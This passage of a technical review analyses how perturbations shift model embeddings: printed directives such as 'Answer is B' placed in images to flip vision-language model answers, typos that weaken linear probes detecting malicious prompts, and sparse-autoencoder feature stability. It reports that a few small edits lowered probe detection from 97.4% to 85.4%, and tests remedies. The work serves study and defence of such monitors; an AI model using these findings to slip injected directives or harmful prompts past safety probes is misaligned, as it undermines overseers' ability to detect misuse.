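| Scaling | 4.8% | 13% | −3.50 | −5.33 |
| Scaling and padding | 5.7% | 16% | −3.63 | −5.23 |
| Rotation | 8.8% | 24% | −3.52 | −4.83 |
| Printed directive | 77.7% | 83% | −0.34 | −0.51 |

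All the geometric changes cause a drift in cosine distance of less than 10% of the distance between unrelated images. The figure for rotation is higher in L2 distance, at 24%, because cosine distance compresses small movements. For directives, the two measures nearly agree because the drift is close to the distance between unrelated inputs.

The average of 78% has a standard deviation of 89%, so it does not describe a typical image. Some directives must have changed the embedding far less than switching to an unrelated image does, and others more. This spread also brings Cohen's d closer to 0. If the distances had varied only as much as they did for sideways shifts, the same gap between the averages would have given a d of about −0.9.

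Wani and colleagues interpret the result as hidden instability, in which the embedding moves towards those of unrelated images while the answer stays the same. The published averages do not establish this, because they combine images whose answers changed with images whose answers did not. The model chose a different option after about a fifth of the directives, and those cases may account for much of the drift. Reporting drift for the unchanged answers alone would test the interpretation directly, and measuring the margins for those answers would show whether they had also come closer to changing. In sample images with added noise, Wani and colleagues did find that the margin shrank before the answer changed.

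### New text in the image and in the answer

Drift in the free answers also includes changes in their wording. Wani and colleagues acknowledge this and say they base their conclusions about drift on the last token before the answer and on answers chosen from the options. Yet the figure of 78% comes from the free answers, where directives caused a cosine distance of 0.180, compared with 0.037 in answers chosen from the options. For Qwen3-VL-2B, Wani and colleagues do not give distances between unrelated images at the other four points, so the drift at those points cannot be compared with them.

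Some of the drift may also be a correct response to the text that the directives add. A phrase such as "Answer is B" means little until the options have letters, so drift that reflects its meaning should exceed the drift from random strings by a larger factor when the prompt lists the options. Results for a second model, Gemma-3-4B, support this. At the last token before the answer to an open question, directives caused 1.5 times as much cosine drift as random strings (0.043 versus 0.028). When the prompt listed the options, they caused 3.2 times as much (0.032 versus 0.010).

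A model can register a directive without obeying it. When Qwen3-VL-2B was right at first, directives made it wrong in 10.7% of cases. When it was wrong at first, they made it right in 22% of cases. Only one of the three directives named the correct option, so a model that always obeyed would be corrected in 33% of cases. Wani and colleagues therefore count the 22% as resistance. But if all the corrections came from the directive that named the correct option, the model followed that directive about two thirds of the time. It may often have given the correct option a high probability already, so that a small increase was enough to change its answer.

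Wani and colleagues call their estimate a lower bound on severity, because more similar pairs of images would be closer together and make the drift look larger. But the distance from a clean image to other images that carry the directive could be larger, making the drift look smaller, as in the example of the captioned photographs. Measuring the distance from each clean image to other images with the same directive would show whether its own labelled version is still the closest. If it is, the embedding has gained information about the text without losing what identifies the image.

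### Larger models

The ratio for directives was not as high in Gemma-3. In free answers on SEEDBench, directives caused drift equal to 18% of the distance between unrelated images in the 4B version and 21% in the 12B version. In the 4B version, rotation caused slightly more drift than directives (0.045 versus 0.042), so the order of the perturbations also varies between models.

The flip rates for eight models are as follows.

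| Model | Accuracy on clean images | Flips from directives | Images with at least one flip |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 61.7% | 19.2% | 37.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 65.4% | 27.0% | 47.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 65.7% | 19.6% | 39.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 44.1% | 34.3% | 54.7% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B | 33.0% | 7.6% | 19.9% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 55.9% | 8.7% | 25.5% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 47.0% | 20.3% | 47.1% |
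| Gemma-3-12B | 53.0% | 31.6% | 67.1% |

The smallest model in each family had the lowest flip rates, which supports the conclusion that greater size does not make models more robust. Flip rates did not rise steadily with size, though, since Qwen3-VL-8B flipped less often than the 4B version. Wani and colleagues do not rely on the 32B version, whose accuracy was unusually low under their scoring method. A low flip rate can also indicate a weak model, since a model that chose option A for every image would never flip. LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B was right only a third of the time.

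Wani and colleagues also report that embeddings drift more in the larger Gemma model, but unrelated images are further apart in that model too. In free answers, sideways shifts caused a cosine distance of 0.024 in the 4B version and 0.033 in the 12B version, while the distance between unrelated images was 0.229 in the 4B version and 0.314 in the 12B version. The ratio of drift to the distance between unrelated images was therefore 10.5% in both. For rotation, it fell from 20% in the smaller model to 18% in the larger one. Answers still flipped more often in the larger model, in 14.5% of sideways shifts compared with 9.7%. The extra flips must have another cause, such as smaller margins or a change in which directions affect the answer.

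### Whether the embeddings changed length

Wani and colleagues do not report embedding norms, but their figures for cosine and L2 distance give some indication of them. If a perturbation does not change an embedding's norm, that norm equals the L2 distance divided by √(2(1 − cos)).

For open questions, sideways shifts gave a cosine of 0.989 and an L2 distance of 226 at the last token before the answer. If all images behaved alike, the embedding norm would be 226 / √0.022, or about 1,520. Directives gave a cosine of 0.866 and a distance of 1,027 at the same token, which implies a norm of about 1,980. Both comparisons start from the same clean embeddings, so the two norms should agree.

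A change in the embedding's length could explain the mismatch. If the clean norm is 1,520 and directives affect every image identically, they would have to lengthen the embedding by about 32% or shorten it by about 59%.

Averaging could also explain it. L2 distance grows with the square root of cosine distance, so when drift varies between images, the average L2 distance is lower than the average cosine suggests, and the calculation gives too small a norm. For example, suppose every embedding has a length of 1,980 before and after a shift. If 41% of the images do not drift and the rest drift equally, the average cosine similarity is 0.989 and the average L2 distance is 226, as reported. Drift from sideways shifts was uneven in the free answers, where its standard deviation was more than three times its average.

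Reporting the norm ratio for each image would help decide between these explanations. Ratios around 1.3 for directives would suggest a change in length, while ratios close to 1 in nearly all images would leave averaging as the likely cause. In Gemma-3-4B the same calculation gives 315 for shifts and 349 for directives, so any change in length was probably smaller there.

### Variation between neighbouring patches

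An average over a whole image can hide a rearrangement of its parts. To detect this, Wani and colleagues used Dirichlet energy, which measures how much the vectors of neighbouring patches differ:

E(Z) = sum of ‖z − z′‖² over all pairs of neighbouring patches,

where Z is the grid of patch vectors. A low energy means that neighbours are similar. Suppose four patches form a square and each has a single number as its embedding. With 1 and 1 in the top row and 3 and 3 in the bottom row, the two vertical pairs each contribute 4, and the energy is 8. If the rows become 1, 3 and 3, 1, all four neighbouring pairs contribute 4 and the energy rises to 16. The average is 2 in both cases, so mean pooling would register no drift.

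The measure responded differently to different perturbations. In Qwen3-VL-2B, energy rose by an average of 10 for sideways shifts and fell by an average of 34 for directives and 73 for rotation. The standard deviations were 67, 60 and 100, so individual images varied widely. The tables do not give the energy of the clean images, so it is also hard to tell whether these changes are large. Like L2 distance, energy depends on vector length, so lengthening every patch vector by 10% raises it by 21%, even if no pattern has changed.

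Dirichlet energy added little to predicting flips. Wani and colleagues write that images whose answers flipped had larger changes in energy, but the differences were small. For sideways shifts, the average change was 15 among flips and 10 overall. For rotation, it was smaller among flips, at −67 compared with −73 overall. The reported correlations between the change in energy and embedding drift among flips ranged from 0.06 to 0.15, so one explains at most about 2% of the variation in the other. These weak correlations show that the two measures capture different things, but pure noise would also correlate weakly with drift.

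The effect did not have the same direction in Gemma-3. On MMMU, a test with questions from many academic subjects, rotation raised the energy in both versions of the model, and directives barely changed it. Wani and colleagues take the close agreement between the two versions as evidence that the pattern does not depend on model size. However, the averages over all images are identical to two decimals for most perturbations, as one would expect if both versions use the same image encoder.

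### Typing errors and the angle between prompts

David and colleagues made a much smaller change to the input by replacing a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard. They used 100 prompts of 100 to 300 words and three language models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. At the misspelled token, the internal vector turned by 43° to 56° on average (cosines of 0.73 to 0.56), depending on the model and layer, while its length stayed nearly the same.

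For comparison, David and colleagues give an angle of 34.6° between different prompts. *Your Model Reads Through Typos. Your Probe Doesn't*, a post from Zenity Labs, where they work, concludes that a typo rotates a prompt's representation by more than the angle between two unrelated prompts.

The larger angle comes from the misspelled token, but the 34.6° angle comes from the end-of-turn token, a marker that closes every user message, in layer 31 of Llama. Because this marker is the same in every prompt, its vectors are probably more alike than those of ordinary words. The table shows the effects of single edits at the end-of-turn token.

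| Edit | Tokens before the end | Angle at the end | Share of the angle between prompts | Share of the cosine distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Missing space | 10 | 3.4° | 10% | 1% |
| Neighbouring key | 10 | 4.7° | 14% | 2% |
| Question mark to full stop | 1 | 7.9° | 23% | 5% |
| Question mark to slash | 1 | 26.4° | 76% | 59% |

At comparable positions, an error ten tokens from the end turned the vector by about a seventh of the angle between prompts. To judge the 43° to 56° turn at the misspelled token, one would need to know how far the vector turns when a different, correctly spelled word is put in the same place.

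The last column converts the angles to cosine distance, the scale that Wani and colleagues used for their percentages. Sideways shifts produce a drift of 4.1% by cosine distance, which is about 20% by angle.

An error near the end of a short prompt can cause drift larger than the reference distance between unrelated inputs. When David and colleagues changed "France" to "Crance" in "What is the capital of France?", the end-of-turn vector turned by 44.2°. Llama replied that the user probably meant France and then gave the right answer, so some of this drift probably represented the misspelling correctly, like the drift from text printed on an image.

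### How the effect fades

The rotation shrinks quickly over the tokens that follow. About ten tokens after the error, it was below 15% of its initial size in Llama, and it declined similarly in the deepest layers that David and colleagues measured in the other two models. Drift also accumulates across errors. When a second error came 15 to 25 tokens after the first, the drift then settled at 1.8 to 2.0 times the drift from one error.

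In a late layer, the drift of the vector at a corrupted token, such as a misspelling, is a poor guide to whether the answer will change, because later layers may no longer use that position. Garg and Beck ran corrupted inputs through language models, replaced the vectors at some positions with clean ones, and measured the change in the correct answer's score. In the first layer of their ten-layer model, replacing a vector at a corrupted position had about 20 times as much effect as replacing one at an uncorrupted position. By the third or fourth layer, replacing vectors at uncorrupted positions had the larger effect, and in late layers nearly all the effect came from the last position. Pretrained models followed the same broad pattern.

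David and colleagues also checked whether errors changed the models' replies, and found that drift often, but not always, occurred without a change in the reply. They used another language model to compare 594 pairs of replies to clean and misspelled prompts. In 94.6% of pairs, it judged that the models had interpreted both prompts as the same request. With a few errors near the end of the message, 82% to 96% of the replies were equivalent, depending on the model and the type of prompt. With errors in every second word, the range was 50% to 76%.

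### Effects on classifiers that read internal vectors

Even when a model's reply stays the same after a prompt is edited, a separate classifier that reads the same vectors can become less accurate. David and colleagues trained a linear probe to detect malicious prompts from Llama's end-of-turn vector, using 168,440 examples from 29 datasets. They set its threshold so that it wrongly flagged 1% of harmless prompts. The probe caught 97.4% of malicious prompts when the text was clean and 85.4% after an average of 3.3 small edits, most of them near the end. AUROC, which measures how well the probe ranks malicious prompts above harmless ones, fell only from 0.998 to 0.993, so it barely reflected the drop in detection.

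A small neural network that read the same vector lost 12.5 percentage points, about as much as the linear probe. Reading more tokens helped, but the benefit depended on where the errors were. The next table gives the losses in percentage points.

| What the classifier reads | Edits near the end | Errors in every second word |
| --- | --- | --- |
| End-of-turn token | 12.0 | 6.9 |
| Average of the last 16 tokens | 0.9 | 4.5 |
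| All tokens, equally weighted | 0.3 | 16.8 |
| All tokens, weighted by attention | 0.5 | 3.8 |

Averaging dilutes an error that affects a few tokens, but not errors spread throughout the message. Learned attention can give more weight to the tokens that remain informative.

David and colleagues tested two remedies that keep the linear probe. Training it on text with random edits reduced the loss from 12.0 to 3.7 points. The second remedy helped more. It adds a fixed suffix of about 30 tokens after the user's message and trains the probe on the vector at the end of the suffix, where the effect of the errors has faded. The system discards the suffix before the model replies. With this method, the probe caught 99.3% of malicious prompts in clean text and 98.7% after the edits.

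Distance from the errors is only part of the explanation. Putting the suffix in a separate system message left about half as much rotation as putting the same words at the end of the user's message.

These results come from datasets the probe had seen in training. David and colleagues also trained probes with one dataset left out and tested them on that dataset. Across the seven datasets that contained both harmless and malicious prompts, the ordinary probe caught only 38.9% of malicious prompts in clean text, and the edits reduced this by 3.5 percentage points. The suffix raised detection in clean text to 47.2%, but the edits then reduced it by 4.5 points, so the suffix did not make the probe less sensitive to typing errors on unfamiliar data.

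## Experiments that track individual sparse features

The angle between two embeddings does not show what content changed. When a typing error rotates a language model's internal vector by more than 40°, as in David and colleagues' tests, we cannot tell from the angle alone whether the vector lost the word's meaning or gained a record of the misspelling.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) express an embedding as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, which allows a more detailed comparison. People can often tell what a feature represents from the texts that activate it. One feature might be active wherever a text mentions watermelons. Researchers can record which features a perturbation switches on or off, and how much each feature's activation rises or falls.

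### How a sparse autoencoder rewrites an embedding

An SAE computes an activation for every feature in its dictionary, then rebuilds the embedding from those activations:

z = φ(We + b),

ê = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_F d_F + c.

Here z lists the activations of the F features, d₁ to d_F are the features' directions, and ê is the reconstruction. Training adjusts W, b, c and the directions so that ê comes close to e. The function φ sets most activations to 0, and it has several common versions:

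- ReLU sets negative values to 0, and a training penalty on the sum of the activations pushes many more of them to 0.
- TopK keeps the k highest values, such as the highest 64, and discards the rest.
- JumpReLU keeps a value only if it exceeds a threshold, which training sets separately for each feature.

The toy embedding (3, 4, 0) equals 5 × (0.6, 0.8, 0), so an SAE with (0.6, 0.8, 0) among its directions can rebuild it from one feature with an activation of 5. Real SAEs are much larger, and those that Mei and Ma study have 16,384 to 65,536 features. Where the number of active features is known, typically 18 to 92 are active at a given token.

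### Measures of change in the features

Feature overlap, |A ∩ A′| / |A ∪ A′|, is also called Jaccard overlap. Two further shares, which use the same sets of active features A (clean) and A′ (perturbed), separate gains from losses:

newly active share = |A′ \ A| / |A′|,

newly inactive share = |A \ A′| / |A|.

Some researchers compare only the k most active features of each embedding and report the share of features the two lists have in common. This top-k overlap, s, is always at least as high as the Jaccard overlap of the same lists, which equals s / (2 − s). For example, a top-k overlap of 70% corresponds to a Jaccard overlap of about 54%.

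A feature's signed change is its perturbed activation minus its clean activation. It measures how much the feature changed, which these counts leave out. Suppose five features change as follows.

| Feature | Clean activation | Perturbed activation | Signed change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 1.2 | −1.8 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0 | −0.2 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.3 | +0.3 |

The feature overlap is 3/5, and the newly active and newly inactive shares are both 1/4. Both switches involve very small activations. Feature 2 changes more than three times as much as features 4 and 5 combined, but its change doesn't affect any of the counts.

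### Replacing one word with a synonym

*Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* (Li, Srinivas and colleagues, 2025) measured how many features remain after a harmless edit. A language model generated 50 versions of each input, replacing one word with a synonym in each. The researchers added a short instruction, "The previous sentence is about", and read the features at the end. Across five SAEs on two Gemma models and one Llama model, the top-k feature overlap with the original input ranged from 66.2% to 73.4%. In both Gemma models, the larger dictionary had a slightly lower overlap.

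None of the individual features that the researchers selected switched on or off. The way they selected features explains much of the apparent conflict with the loss of about 30% of the top features. To test for switching off, they chose the features with the highest activations, which would have to drop the most to become inactive. To test for switching on, they chose those with the lowest activations, but they suspect that many of these are dead, meaning that no input activates them. The result therefore shows that the strongest features stay active when a word is replaced with a synonym, while weaker ones may still switch on or off.

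Word changes that an attacker designs to disturb the features affect them more than synonyms do. Li and colleagues used these changes to test whether the underlying language model had also lost the content. They trained linear probes on the model's own vectors to detect a broad property of each text, such as whether it was harmful or whether a headline was about business. The probes missed the property at most 4.5 percentage points more often on the altered texts than on the originals, and in four of twelve tests the miss rate did not rise.

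A linear probe could thus still identify the broad topic from the model's vectors when many SAE features had changed. Li and colleagues go further and conclude that the changes left the model's activations largely intact. The probe cannot establish that, because its score stays the same when activations shift at right angles to its weights. Some of the changed features may have recorded real differences that the probe did not use.

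### How a cutoff turns small changes into switches

Part of the turnover in features comes from the cutoff in φ. Suppose a TopK SAE keeps two features, and the three highest scores are 5, 2.01 and 1.99. If a perturbation lowers the second score and raises the third by only 0.02 each, the third feature replaces the second, and the feature overlap falls from 1 to 1/3.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, measured how often selected features drop out when a text is paraphrased. They trained TopK SAEs with 12,288 features and k set to 128 on layer 8 of GPT-2, and compared short texts with paraphrases they had checked by hand. They sorted the selected features into eight equal groups by how far each feature's score was above the cutoff. After paraphrasing, 94.1% of features dropped out in the group nearest the cutoff and 0.6% in the group furthest from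 it. The average across the groups was about half.

Two details of the method probably raise these rates. Huang and colleagues trained the SAE on the vectors of single tokens but tested it on averages over up to 64 tokens, which may contain weak signals from many features. The groups also contain almost exactly 128 features per pair of texts, so they seem to include features that TopK selected but whose scores were not positive. The SAE sets such features to 0, so losing them changes nothing. The order of the groups is more reliable than the exact percentages. In six other layers of GPT-2, the distance above the cutoff also predicted which features would drop out, with an AUROC of 0.747 to 0.850.

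Rare features were the least likely to stay active after a paraphrase. Those active at 0.5% to 5% of tokens did so in 58.5% of cases, compared with 95.6% for features active at half of all tokens or more. Raising k from 32 to 128 reduced the rate for rare features from 64.5% to 49.7%, while changing the size of the dictionary had little effect. A higher k also gave better reconstructions, so an SAE that scores better on this usual measure can give a less stable list of features. Huang and colleagues added a training term that keeps a text's features ranked above the nearest competing features in the paraphrase. On new texts, this raised the rate for rare features in GPT-2 from 46.7% to 55.5%. The gain was only 1.7 points in a Qwen model, and in Gemma-2-9B the rate fell slightly.

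A feature can also fail to respond to a text that clearly fits it. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) gave a language model 15 examples that activate a feature, asked it for ten similar texts, and measured the share that activated the feature, which they call the feature's sensitivity. In an SAE with a million features on Gemma 2 2B, 82 of 1,347 easily interpretable features had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less. People who did not know where the texts came from rated 79% of the texts that failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of the texts that did activate it.

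Average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 in SAEs with 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 in those with a million. At a fixed dictionary size, SAEs with more active features had higher sensitivity, but Huang and colleagues found the opposite for rare features. The results may differ because Tian and colleagues start mostly from texts in which a feature is strongly active, while Huang and colleagues also count cases just above the cutoff, which become more common as the number of active features rises.

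Feature overlap tends to overstate how much content a perturbation removes. A feature may go to 0 because its score fell just below a cutoff, or because it never activated on all the texts that fit its description. Reporting signed changes in activation alongside the overlap helps identify the cutoff cases, since a barely active feature can decrease only slightly.

### Six kinds of change to a prompt

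A single perturbed prompt also mixes changes that would recur in similar prompts with changes specific to its wording. To separate them, Mei and Ma used 1,000 short prompts in 12 content categories and 27 existing SAEs on eight language models, from GPT-2 and Pythia-70M to Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They changed each prompt in six ways and compared the features at the last token of a phrase that every version keeps. The examples in the table alter a sentence in which Maya buys two concert tickets.

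| Kind of change | Example | Feature overlap | Newly active | Newly inactive | Relative response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Irrelevant context | Add a sentence about an office window | 0.38 | 46% | 47% | 1.47 |
| Distractor context | Add a note about bicycles, to be ignored | 0.36 | 49% | 49% | 1.34 |
| Instruction wrapper | Add a request to restate and answer | 0.39 | 45% | 45% | 1.20 |
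| Format wrapper | Put "Prompt:" in front | 0.38 | 50% | 48% | 1.16 |
| Punctuation | Insert a comma | 0.69 | 20% | 19% | 0.53 |
| Word replacement | Change "Maya" to "Olivia" | 0.78 | 13% | 13% | 0.31 |

The last column compares the average size of recurring feature changes, scaled so that the six kinds of perturbation average 1 in each SAE. Added context and wrappers replaced nearly half of the active features, while the two local edits replaced a fifth or less. Added context and wrappers also produced larger responses than the local edits in all 27 SAEs and, averaged over the SAEs, for all 1,000 prompts.

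An overlap of 0.78 for a replaced word is much higher than in the synonym experiment, where top-k overlaps of 66% to 73% correspond to Jaccard overlaps of 0.49 to 0.58. Where the features were measured may explain much of the gap. Li and colleagues measured them after the whole altered text, whereas Mei and Ma measured them at the end of a phrase that stays intact. These language models also process text from left to right, so an edit after that phrase cannot affect the features there.

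The shares of newly active and newly inactive features were equal, but among the features with large recurring changes, decreases made up 59% to 77% of the total change, depending on the kind. To trace the source of the response in Pythia, Mei and Ma blocked the model's attention to the added text. The response to irrelevant context fell to 5.5% of its original size, and the response to a distracting task fell to 9.6%.

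### Selecting changes that recur

To find the recurring changes, Mei and Ma applied each kind of change in five ways, with three wordings of each. They then selected features for each prompt and kind of change in three steps.

They first averaged each feature's absolute change over the versions, so that a rise in one version couldn't cancel a fall in another, and kept the 400 features with the highest averages. They then averaged over the wordings and kept the features that changed in at least four of the five ways. At least 80% of those changes also had to go in the same direction, so with five observations, at most one could disagree. From the remaining features, they kept up to 20, choosing those with the largest changes.

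Mei and Ma chose features using one wording of each of the five ways and tested them on the other two wordings. The chosen features moved in the expected direction in 95.2% of cases, compared with 75.8% for features picked at random from the same 400. When they left one of the five ways out of the selection and tested on it, the figure was still 89.4%.

### How a feature's change reaches a readout

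A large recurring change in features does not necessarily affect a decision. Mei and Ma tested this with two linear readouts that use SAE features from Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B to separate harmful prompts from benign ones. They trained the readouts on clean prompts and then kept the weights fixed.

As with any linear score, each feature adds its weight times its change. Let w be a feature's weight and δ₁ to δₙ its changes in n versions of a prompt. Let y be +1 if the correct answer lies on the positive side of the threshold and −1 if it lies on the negative side. The feature's average effect on the margin is

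effect = y w (δ₁ + … + δₙ) / n.

The average change depends on how far the feature moves and on how consistently it moves in one direction. Mei and Ma separate the two with

A = (|δ₁| + … + |δₙ|) / n,

η = s (δ₁ + … + δₙ) / (|δ₁| + … + |δₙ|),

where A is the average size of the change, s is +1 or −1 for the direction found during selection, and η measures agreement with that direction. Multiplying A by η and by s gives back the average change, because s² = 1. Hence

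effect = y w s A η,

and its size is |w| × A × |η|. If the feature moves in the selected direction every time, η is 1. If its rises and falls cancel, η is 0.

Suppose a harmful prompt has five altered versions, a positive score means "harmful", and three features change.

| Feature | Weight | Changes in the five versions | Average size | Agreement | Effect on margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
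| P | 0.5 | −2, −2, −2, −2, −2 | 2 | 1 | −1.0 |
| Q | 3 | 2, −2, 1, −1, 0 | 1.2 | 0 | 0 |
| R | −0.4 | −2, −2, −1, −1, 1 | 1.4 | 0.71 | +0.4 |

Feature Q has by far the largest weight but no average effect. Features P and R both fall, but R's fall raises the margin because its weight is negative. Together the features reduce the margin by 0.6. A prompt with a clean margin of 0.5 ends up at −0.1 on average and is misclassified, while one with a clean margin of 2 ends up at 1.4.

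The average can also mislead. In the second version, Q alone lowers the score by 6, so even the prompt with a margin of 2 fails. Mei and Ma's selection would miss this error because it would keep P and R but reject Q, whose changes have no consistent direction.

### Predicting which decisions fail

The size of the feature changes was almost unrelated to the readouts' loss of margin. The rank correlation between the average size of the selected changes and the loss of margin was 0.12 in Gemma and −0.03 in Llama. Cosine similarity between the complete lists of activations predicted the loss no better, with correlations of 0.08 and −0.02 when signed so that higher values meant greater risk. When Mei and Ma ranked the Gemma cases by response size, the top fifth contained 18.8% of the errors, about as many as a random fifth would.

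The same mismatch between the size of the response and the effect on the margin appears across kinds of input change. In Llama, extra punctuation caused less than half the response that irrelevant context did, but it reduced the margin by 0.46 on average, while irrelevant context left the margin almost unchanged.

The direction of a change matters even when its size is the same. In Gemma, context and wrappers reduced the margin of benign prompts by 0.34 more than local edits did, but reduced that of harmful prompts by 0.37 less. Relative to local edits, they therefore shifted both groups' scores towards "harmful" by nearly the same amount. A shared shift largely preserves AUROC, as in Varshney's demonstration. The readouts' AUROC stayed above 0.90 under every kind of change, but between 4.2% and 9.5% of the decisions still changed.

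To predict failures, Mei and Ma used prompts that the readouts classified correctly when unaltered. They estimated each feature's effect from five altered versions of each prompt and tested on ten others. A case counted as a failure if the readout misclassified at least two of the ten. The table gives the AUROC for predicting these failures.

| Information used | Gemma 3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
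| Clean margin | 0.863 | 0.901 |
| Clean margin and effects of about 20 selected features | 0.935 | 0.958 |
| Clean margin and effects of all features | 0.965 | 0.964 |

The clean margin is already a strong predictor. Adding the signed effects of about 20 features gives most of the improvement available from the complete readouts, which have 415 and 862 nonzero weights. Mei and Ma used the correct labels to compute the margins, but every clean prediction in this test was correct, so the clean decision gives the same sign as the label. Someone without labels could therefore run the same calculation to predict which decisions will change, though not which are wrong.

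This result does not depend heavily on selecting features by recurrence. Features selected for a different kind of change did nearly as well. In Gemma, reviewing the riskiest fifth of cases caught 86.5% of errors with those features, 89.2% with the matching features and 68.9% with the clean margin alone. Computing signed effects requires the readout, which also makes it possible to choose features directly by their effects. Twenty features chosen that way accounted for over 90% of the total absolute effect on new versions, compared with 43% in Gemma and 56% in Llama for those chosen by recurrence. Selection by recurrence is more useful for finding which features respond to a change before anyone has chosen a readout.

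These results depend on linear, frozen readouts, which add up fixed multiples of the activations and so make the decomposition exact. In the later layers of a language model, the effect of one feature can depend on others, so a sum of separate effects may be wrong. Restoring the selected features to their clean values reversed about 72% of the readouts' errors, but Mei and Ma made this change only inside the readout, so it does not show that the language model would have answered differently. The evidence also comes from one task and mainly from one layer per model. At two other layers of Llama, the selected features and the clean margin together gave AUROCs of 0.905 and 0.806, compared with 0.958 at the main layer.

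### Whether another training run finds the same features

SAEs trained from different random starting weights learn different dictionaries. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs with 131,000 features on the same part of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random seed. The SAEs shared 30% of their features across seeds. A list of the features that a typing error switches off may therefore depend on the seed as well as the language model.

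In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on one layer of GPT-2. They counted a feature as reappearing in another SAE if that SAE had a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. About 52% of features were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. Longer training reduced the unstable share only to about 8%. SAEs with ReLU and a sparsity penalty had almost no unstable features, but their reconstructions were less accurate.

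Unstable features were active less often and tended to mark surface details such as word fragments. Gerasimov and colleagues removed random sets of features from the reconstruction, taking four times as many unstable features as stable ones to make up for their lower frequency. Removing the stable features still damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more.

Individual unstable features rarely reappeared across runs, but the subspace they spanned did. They occupied fewer dimensions than stable features, and the main directions of their subspace in one SAE also described the unstable features of other SAEs well. Gerasimov and colleagues infer that different runs often represent the same subspace with different axes. They simulated 100 known features in 32 dimensions and confined 20 of them to a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly with every seed,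 but the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The simulation shows that sharing a plane can make features unstable, but the team acknowledges that it does not prove every unstable feature arises this way.

The choice of feature directions can change the measured drift. Suppose one SAE has the directions (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and another has (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0.8, −0.6, 0). Both can reconstruct the clean embedding (3, 4, 0) and the rotated one (4, 3, 0) exactly.

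| Dictionary | Clean activations | Perturbed activations | Feature overlap | L2 distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First SAE | 3, 4 | 4, 3 | 1 | 1.41 |
| Second SAE | 5, 0 | 4.8, 1.4 | 1/2 | 1.41 |

The same drift turns on a feature in one dictionary but not in the other, even though the distance moved within the plane is identical. If real unstable features behave like this, measuring drift within their shared subspace should give more reproducible results than counting features. Gerasimov and colleagues did not test this on perturbed inputs.

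The features that look most important are not always stable across seeds. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, ranked features by how much a language model's loss rose when they removed each one from the reconstruction. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the top 50 features did not reappear when the SAE was trained with another seed. The cause is a single direction that holds about 97% of the variance in the layer studied, produced by the same kind of outlier coordinates that dominate cosine similarity. An SAE can reconstruct this direction from one feature that points along it, or from several that point partly along it and whose other components cancel. Each training run finds a different set, and removing one feature from the set disrupts the cancellation and raises the loss, so every feature in it looks important.

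When Delisle and Tan trained SAEs on vectors without the dominant direction, between 73% and 99.5% of the top 50 features reappeared in the affected models. The features that had shared the direction made up only about 1% of the dictionary, so random removal like Gerasimov and colleagues' would rarely have included many of them. The two results are therefore compatible, and both studies examined GPT-2.

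Mei and Ma's method starts by picking the largest changes, so it may select such features. They did check that unusually large activations were not driving the results. When they divided each feature's change by its usual activation, the six kinds of change kept almost the same order, and context and wrappers still caused larger responses than local edits in all 27 SAEs. However, they used one SAE for each layer, so it is unknown whether another seed would lead to similar features and the same gain in predicting failures.

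Training many SAEs to find out which features are stable takes a lot of compute. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) predicted stability from a single run instead. They used six simple statistics to separate stable from unstable features in Pythia-70M, with an AUROC of 0.869. The best single sign was a high cosine between a feature's direction and its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Stability also depended heavily on k. About 64% of features were stable at k = 64 and 56% at k = 128, but only 3% at k = 256, where most features were rarely or never active. Researchers studying drift could use such predictions to leave out features unlikely to reappear, though Lim and colleagues tested only TopK SAEs on fairly small models.

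### Drift that the features leave out

Even a reproducible list of features omits whatever the SAE fails to rebuild. Write the embedding as e = ê + r, where r is the reconstruction error, and let δ_f be the change in feature f. If a linear readout with weights w uses the embedding itself, its score changes by

w · (e′ − e) = Σ δ_f (w · d_f) + w · (r′ − r).

The sum runs over the features and weights each one by how closely its direction aligns with the readout. No feature-level measure includes the last term. Mei and Ma's readouts avoid this term because they take the features as input, but most classifiers take the embedding.

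Explained variance, the usual measure of an SAE's quality, can make this term look negligible. Delisle and Tan's SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance, but almost all of the total lay along the dominant direction. The SAEs left 33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained. A readout that depends on the unexplained part could change its decision with little change in the features. Computing w · (r′ − r) for each input would show how much of the score change the features account for, and it requires only the two embeddings, their reconstructions and the readout's weights.

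## Measures that compare whole sets of embeddings

Drift measures how far each embedding moves, but many uses of embeddings depend on their positions relative to each other. In search, a query's embedding should lie closer to that of the right document than to those of other documents, and in clustering, the embeddings of similar photographs should lie close together. These relations can remain intact despite a large drift if noise moves every embedding in the same way, but even a small drift can disrupt them if neighbouring embeddings move differently. Dirichlet energy compares neighbouring patches within an image, whereas the measures below compare many images or texts at once.

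### Relations among inputs and retrieval

Let X be a matrix with one row for each of n clean embeddings, and X′ the matrix of their perturbed versions in the same order. Subtract each column's average to get X̃ and X̃′. Linear CKA is

CKA(X, X′) = ‖X̃′ᵀX̃‖² / (‖X̃ᵀX̃‖ ‖X̃′ᵀX̃′‖),

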